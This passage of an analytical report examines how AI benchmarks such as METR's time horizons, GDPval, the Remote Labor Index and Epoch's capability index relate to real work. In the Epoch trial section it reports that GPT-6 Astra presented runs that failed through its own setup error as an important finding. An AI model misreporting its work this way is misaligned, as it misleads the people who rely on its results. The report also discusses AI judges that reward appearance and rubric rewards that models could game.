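
A reanalysis from November 2026 supports them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

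Bad timings do change the growth rate, though, if the errors are larger for short tasks than for long ones. METR found this when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. METR attributed the difference to the benchmark's low time estimates for the easiest tasks, which gave weaker models horizons that were too short and made later progress look too fast. ErnestScribbler could not test for a similar bias in METR's own data, which would arise if stronger professionals had tended to take on the harder tasks.

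### Readings above 16 hours

By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models failed. It had expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even this version as nearly saturated. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

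Longer tasks would help, but they are hard to keep clean. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained, and that at some point the original measure may not be worth maintaining. Clean tasks of that length have to be unusual ones, such as rebuilding a finished program. As tasks get longer, the clean ones may become less like ordinary work of the same length.

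Without reliable measurements, forecasters have had to extrapolate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons reconstructed from Epoch AI's general capability index with figures from AI companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the reconstructed horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

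That would be evidence of a trend gap as well as a very large level gap. But it compares real work with projected horizons that METR did not measure directly, and four months is a short time to judge a trend. The companies' tasks may also differ from METR's in more than messiness.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles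 roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are messier than any in the 2025 analysis, and they suggest that the newest models are much worse at messy work than at clean work. They can't yet show a trend, because the count of useful designs would be zero whether the models were close to producing one or years away.

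## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: benchmarks made from paid work

Two benchmarks from October 2025 take their tasks from paid work and use human judges instead of automated graders. OpenAI built GDPval, named after gross domestic product. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also produced Humanity's Last Exam, built the Remote Labor Index. At release, the best model on GDPval nearly matched experienced professionals, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed 97.5% of the projects.

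### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* by choosing sectors of the US economy first, then occupations, then tasks. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked from each the five or so occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation met the computer requirement if GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. This gave 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and real estate, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

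Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities, more than any other benchmark in the comparison, and all the benchmarks together cover only 56.5%.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which the model plays an account manager at a company that makes medical equipment. The model gets a spreadsheet of prices and a prospective client's request for a quote. The quote must meet World Health Organization standards that aren't in the files, so the model has to find them on the web. It must return the quote as an Excel file.

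In GDPval, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and its files, then ranks two or more unlabeled versions of the finished work. This takes over an hour on average. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's version beats or ties with the professional's. Removing the labels doesn't fully hide who made each version, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts who compared the same versions agreed only 71% of the time.

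Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score when GDPval was released, 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. Brand and Burnham considered GDPval the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed. They add that the highest possible win rate is unknown, because some of the human work leaves little room for improvement.

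OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis away from GDPval. EconoTimes (2026) noted in October that the company gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The highest score in Mercor's *GDPval*, a separate leaderboard for the 220 public tasks, is 79.9%, but this may not be comparable with OpenAI's results.

### What a GDPval score means for the work

A model can lose a comparison and still have produced something usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losses, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the expert preferred the AI's version. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so if its wins were all usable, and so were the losses not rated "bad" or "catastrophic", about 82% of its work was usable (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71). By that measure, GDPval's win rate understates how often the AI's work is usable. But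 about 3% of the losses were catastrophic, for instance because the model insulted a customer or recommended fraud, and the win rate doesn't distinguish these from milder failures.

Somebody also has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The average time per task is then

time with AI = M + R + (1 − w)H,

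where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, H the time the professional would need alone, and w the model's win rate. H averages 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the professional, but once review and repeated work are included, the average task still takes about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%.

If the other times stayed the same, a win rate of 74% would cut the average to about 219 minutes, a saving of 46%. The time saved would quadruple even though the score would less than double. A benchmark can therefore understate how fast AI is becoming useful, even if it overstates how useful AI is at the start. The calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes and assumes that a failed attempt saves the professional no time.

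### Buying finished freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought past projects from freelancers instead of having experts write new tasks. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, who had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours there. They paid about $41 for each project, including the brief, the input files and the finished product. Fewer than half of the 550 projects passed review. The final set has 240 projects, including a few dozen from other sources, and Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of them private. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

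Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues ruled out about a third of them before they began collecting.

| Work left out | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a client or a team | Tutoring, project management | The agent works alone |
| Depends on a client's live systems | Testing a client's website | The agent has no access to them |
| Shows its results only later | Helping a website rank higher in searches | Graders must judge it on the spot |
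| Won't display in a web browser | Desktop software | Graders use a web-based viewer |
| Needs physical labour | Local photography | The agent works on a computer |
| Is often already within AI's reach | Content writing | It would reveal little about new models |

Most of these rules make the benchmark cleaner by removing work that involves other people, changing surroundings or a long wait for feedback. Excluding writing lowers scores. This is a mild kind of adversarial filtering, which Mazeika and colleagues applied to whole categories rather than single projects. Because results must be viewable on a screen, the collection also tilts towards video, 3D models and design.

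### A pair of earbuds, and how graders judge them

One client's brief asks for five short 3D marketing animations of a new pair of earbuds, showing the silicone tips, the charging case, the left and right markings, and a stem that can be swapped for a fresh battery. The agent gets three pictures of the earbuds from different views, one of the battery and one of the case. It must return the five videos and 3D models of the earbuds and case. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the job, and GPT-5 failed when it attempted the same work.

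The brief states what to deliver, but no program can tell whether a clip is "engaging" or a case looks "sleek". Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They therefore ask three trained evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, with the majority deciding. The AI's version is allowed small flaws if the freelancer's has similar ones.

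Evaluators spend about 11 minutes on each comparison and can stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw. In the first round, the flaws were usually easy to find. Some agents delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. About 18% of the submissions had corrupted files.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Two of the researchers rechecked 50 comparisons and found no good work wrongly rejected. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

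Two features of the grading could make AI look worse than it is. Evaluators know which version is the freelancer's, whereas GDPval's graders are not supposed to know. And every project in the collection is one that a freelancer completed successfully, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. The index does not measure how often a second freelancer would succeed with the same brief and no chance to ask questions. That person would surely fail some projects too, just as METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

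### Three benchmarks of paid work, three levels

Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of investment banking, consulting and corporate law tasks. One task is to work out what shareholders would gain if their company converted into a property investment trust. All three benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work, but their top scores differed widely in February 2026.

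| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder for AI | Real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Short text answers | Video, 3D models, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too | Only what the task needs |
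| Judge | Human experts | AI model with a checklist | Trained human evaluators |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length seems a poor explanation for the low score on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham name it as one reason, alongside AI's general weakness with images and video, and within GDPval, models do win less often on longer tasks. But APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, and models scored well below their GDPval results on it. In later data from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models succeeded on long Remote Labor Index projects about as often as on short ones, or slightly more often. They still couldn't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they completed some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon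 therefore doesn't work for the Remote Labor Index.

The choice of categories alone could account for much of the low first score. If writing had made up 15% of the Remote Labor Index and the best agent had succeeded at half of it, the first score would have been 9.6% instead of 2.5%, even if the agent did no better on the other projects.

Models have improved, but their scores still vary widely between benchmarks. In Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, Gemini 4 Argon leads APEX-Agents with 82.4%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists the same model at 27.4% on Harvey LAB, where it must produce finished legal documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. None of these scores shows how much paid work AI can do.

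Benchmarks made from paid work do help with a comparison that filtered exams left open. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the hardest level of FrontierMath but scored only 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The freelance projects are unlikely to be harder by human standards, since half of them cost $200 or less. AI's abilities are uneven, and its successes in mathematics are a poor guide to how it would do as a freelance animator.

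### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on the Remote Labor Index barely moved at first and then rose quickly.

| Date | Best agent or model | Projects completed to a client's standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. One model is therefore far ahead, and the others still fail about four projects in five.

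Better working conditions explain part of the rise. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and Brand and Burnham suspected that a one-hour limit and missing software had held some models back. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving models up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

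These changes can't explain most of the increase. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software, and scored only 4%. In July, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked under the improved conditions and scored 8.3% and 6.3%, far below the leading models' scores four months later. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, puts its score at 14.6% even if the other 22 count as failures.

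The shape of the curve partly reflects the all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a project has ten parts that succeed or fail independently, and a client accepts it only if all ten are good. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time would complete 2.5% of projects. At 91.5%, it would complete 41%. If agents improved steadily at the parts, the completion rate would barely change at first and then rise quickly. Mazeika and colleagues saw signs of this in 2025. When they had evaluators compare one AI's work with another's, newer models generally did better, although nearly all of them were failing.

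The rise is still strong evidence against the idea that AI improves only where tasks are easy to grade. The projects had no automated grader, most are private, and the benchmark left out writing because AI was already good at it. Wei's "verifier's law" implies that progress on such work should be slow.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond visual work. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, hardware and animation, which make up much of the Remote Labor Index. The score on that index more than doubled from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, but on AA-Briefcase, a different test of knowledge work, it rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Much of the gain on the index may come from particular skills that freelancers' clients want.

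### What an AI judge gets wrong

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. After tuning on four earlier models, it gave them a combined score of about 3%, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then scored two newer models not used in the tuning.

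| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Opus 4.8 was 5 points ahead of the earlier models when humans scored the work, but about 16 points ahead when scored by the AI judge, a cheap grader that had been accurate for the earlier models. This shows a trend gap unusually directly, because the projects and submissions are identical and only the judge differs.

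For example, in one project a client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which AI agents still do poorly. As AI models get better at producing work that looks finished, a judge that mostly checks appearance will overrate them more.

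The judge did rank the models almost correctly. That may help explain how AI improves at work that nobody can grade cheaply. A judge is useful in training as long as it can tell better work from worse, and an AI critic already improves results when it sends work back for revision.

### A complete brief and nobody to ask

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't need a program to check answers, but they keep other features of clean tasks. Each GDPval task has to contain enough context for someone else in the occupation to complete it, and experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a workplace, a company's own software or talking to other people.

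Mazeika and colleagues likewise made sure that each brief was complete, going back to the freelancer when something was missing or unclear. They had to do this to make the test fair, but it means people had asked some of the necessary questions before the agent started work. The agent's instructions include the sentence "Do not ask any questions." A freelancer on the earbuds job could send the client a rough first clip and find out early that the style was wrong. The agent has to guess right the first time, which makes its job harder, but it never has to deal with a client who changes their mind.

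To test how much the supplied context matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. So part of its score on the full tasks depended on help that an employee might not get. The experiment used only one model, and repeating it with newer ones would show whether the drop is shrinking.

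APEX-Agents comes closer to ordinary office conditions because the model has to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. The best score rose from 30% in February to 82.4%, although Mercor has revised the tasks since the first version, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. AI now seems to be able to sort through a cluttered folder, at least usually. However, the clutter is artificial, and the instructions still state exactly what the model should produce.

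None of the three benchmarks gives the model a history with a client or employer. Brand and Burnham point out that this is fairly realistic for freelancers, who often start a job knowing little about the company. It is much less realistic for employees, who have to keep track of policies, earlier decisions and several jobs at once. A high score on the Remote Labor Index would therefore be better evidence about the market for freelance design than about a designer's job inside a company. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

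### Office work and bug fixing

Brand and Burnham compare these benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified. Fixing a well-described bug is real work but only part of a programmer's job, and the same is true of preparing a quote or drawing a floor plan from complete instructions in other jobs. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but think that even models that saturate the benchmarks would change how people work without replacing them. Professionals would spend less time producing things and more time deciding what to ask for and checking the results, as programmers with coding agents already do.

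GDPval estimates that a professional needs 109 minutes to review a task that takes 404 minutes by hand. Even if a model won every comparison and (1 − w)H fell to zero, this review would still take more than a quarter of the original time. Writing a request as complete as the ones in GDPval would take additional time.

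## Epoch AI's capability index and its trial on its own staff's work

A model can lead on one benchmark of paid work and trail on another, so researchers often combine many benchmarks into one measure. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, and it has also tested models on its own staff's work. In November 2026, two models that roughly tied on the index performed very differently on that work.

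### How the index merges benchmarks

A plain average of scores would be unfair, because models take different tests and 60% on a hard test may be better than 90% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

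score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

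WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 by definition. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 3% and 65%. This harder test separates the two models much better but would be useless for comparing GPT-4 with anything weaker.

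Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A program calculates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models have scores on the benchmarks used for each. For this reason, they kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

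The published index uses the same method with larger numbers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Epoch AI found in a September 2026 analysis that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

### Why scores rise together

A single number can summarise so many benchmarks only because their scores are correlated, with models that do well in mathematics also tending to do well in programming and on science questions. Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that one number could describe what a model can do, and they admit that it can't do so fully. Even so, their formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

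Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores in different fields rise together. One is that models have an underlying general ability, a little like IQ in people. This ability might be related to METR's time horizon, or to how much material a model can reason about coherently. The other is that AI companies work on each field separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure that every new model improves in many fields. Scores would then rise together even without an underlying general ability.

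If a general ability drives the scores, models should also get better at work that benchmarks leave out. But if companies improve models one field at a time, a field with no benchmark and few paying customers could fall behind.

The correlation alone is inconclusive. Models from 2026 are better at nearly everything than models from 2023, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across those years, just as the heights of two unrelated children do while both are growing. Comparing models from the same period is more informative.

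Such models do have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the index but 164 on a software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Earlier Claude models beat the formula's predictions on SWE-bench Verified and fell short of them on GeoBench, which tests models on images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

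These differences suggest that some of the improvement is specific to each field, though they are fairly small. Astra scores six points higher in mathematics than in software, which equals about five months of progress at the recent rate if the subject versions are on comparable scales. But every subject here has benchmarks, so the comparison can't show how far models lag in subjects without them.

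### Averaging cannot remove a shared bias

Combining many benchmarks tends to cancel out errors specific to individual tests, such as faulty answer keys or questions that happen to suit a particular model, but not errors that all the tests share.

Suppose R is a model's success rate on real work, g is the amount by which benchmarks overstate it on average, and e_b is the error peculiar to benchmark b. Then

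score on benchmark b = R + g + e_b, and

average of n benchmarks = R + g + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero if the individual errors are independent, but g stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of real work, benchmarks overstate this by 25 points, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. One benchmark would give about 65%, give or take 10 points. The average of 38 would give 65%, give or take 1.6 points, which is much more precise but still 25 points too high.

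Epoch's index is more sophisticated than an average, but it has the same limitation. Adding the same amount to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they used WinoGrande. The data don't show how much harder a week of office work is than WinoGrande, and finding out would require scoring models on that work.

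The index could miss a trend gap in the same way. If messy work depends partly on a second ability that improves half as fast and that no benchmark requires, adding more benchmarks of the same kind will only improve the estimate of the ability they already measure. Even benchmarks made from paid work would not fully solve this, because their tasks, as Brand and Burnham found, are still well defined and fairly self-contained.

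Agreement with other measures can also be misleading. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explain 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that the two methods measure something in common. But METR's tasks are also clean, so both methods could overstate how well AI does messy work.

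But if g is the same for every model, it cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The index would then rate every model too high but still rank them correctly and show how fast they are improving. This can be tested by checking whether two models with the same index score do about equally well on real work.

### An Epoch researcher tests AI on his own job

Before Epoch AI ran a larger trial, Anson Ho, the first author of the paper on the index, tried to get AI to do three of his own tasks. He chose tasks he expected to be relatively difficult for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. He described the results in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026.

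Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, using the published paper and the original site. The rebuilt site worked and looked good, but many of its predictions were far from the original model's, and it had no feature for comparing scenarios.

Ho then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the results of a forecasting survey and asked it to write an article that he had already written. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. It also explained a forecasting error with claims that the data didn't support. Ho gave about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback, and the revisions fixed some problems but introduced others. He decided that it would be easier to start from scratch.

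The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. This takes Ho about two hours, and he calls it boring. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying the text and at one point began reading it from screenshots. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes.

Ho gave AI a 5% chance of writing such an article to his satisfaction by the end of 2026 and a 10% chance for each of the other tasks. He gave it a 50% chance of succeeding at the website by late 2027, publishing by mid-2028, and the article by around the end of 2028. Yet he finds the article easier than the website, so the order doesn't depend only on how hard the tasks are for people.

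This was a test by one person who knew exactly what he wanted, and someone more skilled at using AI might have got better results. Still, a benchmark can easily miss failures like these. The website ran and the article was readable, but Ho couldn't use either.

### Eleven tasks from Epoch's staff

In October 2026 Epoch AI tried the same idea on a larger scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research project design. Six models each attempted every task once, without human help. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

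Epoch AI graded the work against lists of the requirements it would expect a human employee to meet, so the tasks did not need answers that a program could check. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the job, because the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run.

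In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A mistake like this can occur without triggering an error message, so only someone who asks why so many answers are missing will notice it.

Fable 5.1 had a similar problem with judgement when it designed a graphic. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, its chart was so crowded that readers would struggle to find the point, while a human designer's was simple.

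The leading models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgement. This is direct evidence for one factor in the level gap, the difference between success on clean and messy tasks, because the same organisation set and graded both. But the open-ended tasks might also have been harder for people, and 11 tasks are too few to separate the effect of messiness from that of difficulty.

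Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did poorly even on the well-defined tasks. Epoch AI had suggested in August that developers of these models might concentrate on a few important fields, or train for benchmark scores at the expense of the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. The poor results on ordinary coding and analysis fit the second possibility better, but don't establish it.

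### Two tied models, 17 points apart

Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. Hong reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on the index.

| | Index, October | Index, November | Epoch's work, October | Epoch's work, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, then 5.2 | 166 | 174 | 65% | 82% |
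| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 169 | about 174 | 65% | 65% |

Both companies' models scored higher on the index, but only Anthropic's did better on Epoch's work. If the two rounds are comparable, a gain of several index points can come with a large improvement on real work or with none.

So the benchmarks' bias does not seem to be the same for every model, and equal scores on the index are a poor guide to whether two models would be equally useful in an office like Epoch's. The messiness of office work may not be the reason, though. Models also depart from the formula's predictions on ordinary benchmarks, as Claude and Gemini did on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, and Fable 5.2 may just happen to be good at the kinds of work Epoch does.

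The sample is also small, at 11 tasks. If a model's scores varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average would have a standard error of about 6 points. The difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of about 8.5 points, or somewhat less if the same tasks were hard for both. A 17-point lead would then be about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

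In the research tasks, models kept reusing existing ideas, relying on their first attempts, and struggling to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If a model can't recognize better work, it may have trouble revising its own without help.

Two Claude models did match the level of a contractor when they analysed a data center. Their work still fell short of the standard for employees, but people pay for contractors' work, so AI can be worth using before it meets that standard.

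Epoch had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that AI can do is a form of adversarial filtering, so it is less striking that no model met the standard on any task. If Epoch keeps doing this, AI could take over more of its work while scores on the remaining tasks stay low.

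The rule of one attempt without help is also strict. Ho says he usually gets many comments from colleagues on his own drafts, so a human employee's first draft might also fail the standard for finished work. But Hong and colleagues point out that someone has to find and fix every mistake in an AI draft, which takes up some of the time the AI saves.

### How training could favour what benchmarks measure

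The models may be strong at coding and weak in judgement because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For programming, the reward can come from software tests, the same kind of automated grader that a benchmark uses.

In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same bug fix. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model in proportion to

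rᵢ − r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward for that group of attempts. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and those in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug, so a company with enough tasks and tests can repeat this on a huge scale. Articles have no such tests, and Ho argues that writing may improve more slowly than coding because companies can't easily measure whether a change made the writing better. He adds that reasoning before answering seems to help models more with mathematics than with writing.

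This kind of training is the mechanism behind Wei's "verifier's law". The size of any trend gap it causes depends on how well the skills transfer to other work.

Companies also have commercial reasons to favour coding. Ho cites about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay makes software worth roughly nine times as much. AI might therefore be better at coding than writing even if both were equally easy to check.

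Besides their advantage in training, checkable tasks let an agent test its work as it goes, as in MirrorCode. Epoch AI suggests that extra computing time might keep improving results on these tasks long after it stops helping on tasks that are harder to verify.

Some easily checked tasks are still hard for AI. In February, ChatGPT Atlas failed to get an article's footnotes onto a website intact, though a program could check the result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models a more demanding task, which was to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Success could be measured by whether the new technique improved performance. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

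This test used only one human technique, and a published technique is a demanding standard. But the test shows that a measurable goal isn't enough for a model to succeed when it first has to come up with a good idea. Models showed the same weakness in Epoch's research tasks, where they reused existing ideas.

### Whether the gains carry over

Training on checkable tasks could still help with other work if the skills are general. There is fairly good evidence that they carry over to unfamiliar checkable tasks. Epoch AI reports that models do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rarely used programming languages as in common ones, though their training data must have included far less code in the rare ones.

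Another example is Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months. Because the game is nearly a decade old and models contain a lot of information about it, researchers also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs in the sequel and 17% in the original, while top human players win an estimated 95% and 85%, respectively. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so results from the two games are not directly comparable, but Astra's skill clearly didn't depend entirely on information about the original.

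Applying existing skills to a new task is different from learning the task through practice. Epoch AI had models play a long and complicated board game repeatedly. The models played reasonably well from the start but, as of August 2026, improved little or not at all with experience. These results show no sign yet of the on-the-job learning that Kwa and colleagues thought a long enough time horizon might allow.

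It is much less clear how well the gains carry over to work that is hard to check. Epoch AI thinks it possible that models have crossed a threshold beyond which training improves everything at once. The best sign of this in its own trial is Fable 5.2's average of 82% on work that people graded by hand, which would be surprising if models improved only where programs could grade them. The large rise on the Remote Labor Index is another sign. But GPT-6.2 Astra's average did not change, which shows that a model can improve on benchmarks without improving on work that is hard to check.

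These results also can't show that skills carried over from checkable tasks, because Anthropic might have trained Fable 5.2 directly on design and research, using some other source of reward. A clean test would be to train two copies of the same model, give one of them extra practice on checkable tasks only, and have people grade both on office work.

### Rewards from AI judges

One possible source of reward for such work is an AI judge with a rubric, a list of things that good work should contain. The judge marks each item k as met (mₖ = 1) or not met (mₖ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

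r = Σ wₖmₖ / Σ wₖ.

For a chart, the items might be correct data, labelled axes, a named source, colours that fit the house style and a clear main point. If the five items have equal weight, a crowded chart like Fable 5.1's could meet the first four and score 0.8.

Subtracting the average partly prevents this from training models to produce crowded charts. Once every attempt meets the first four items, only the last one affects rᵢ − r̄. Training can then teach the model to make its point clearly, provided that the judge can tell when a chart does so. If the judge can't, the remaining differences in reward are noise, or they favour whatever the judge mistakes for clarity.

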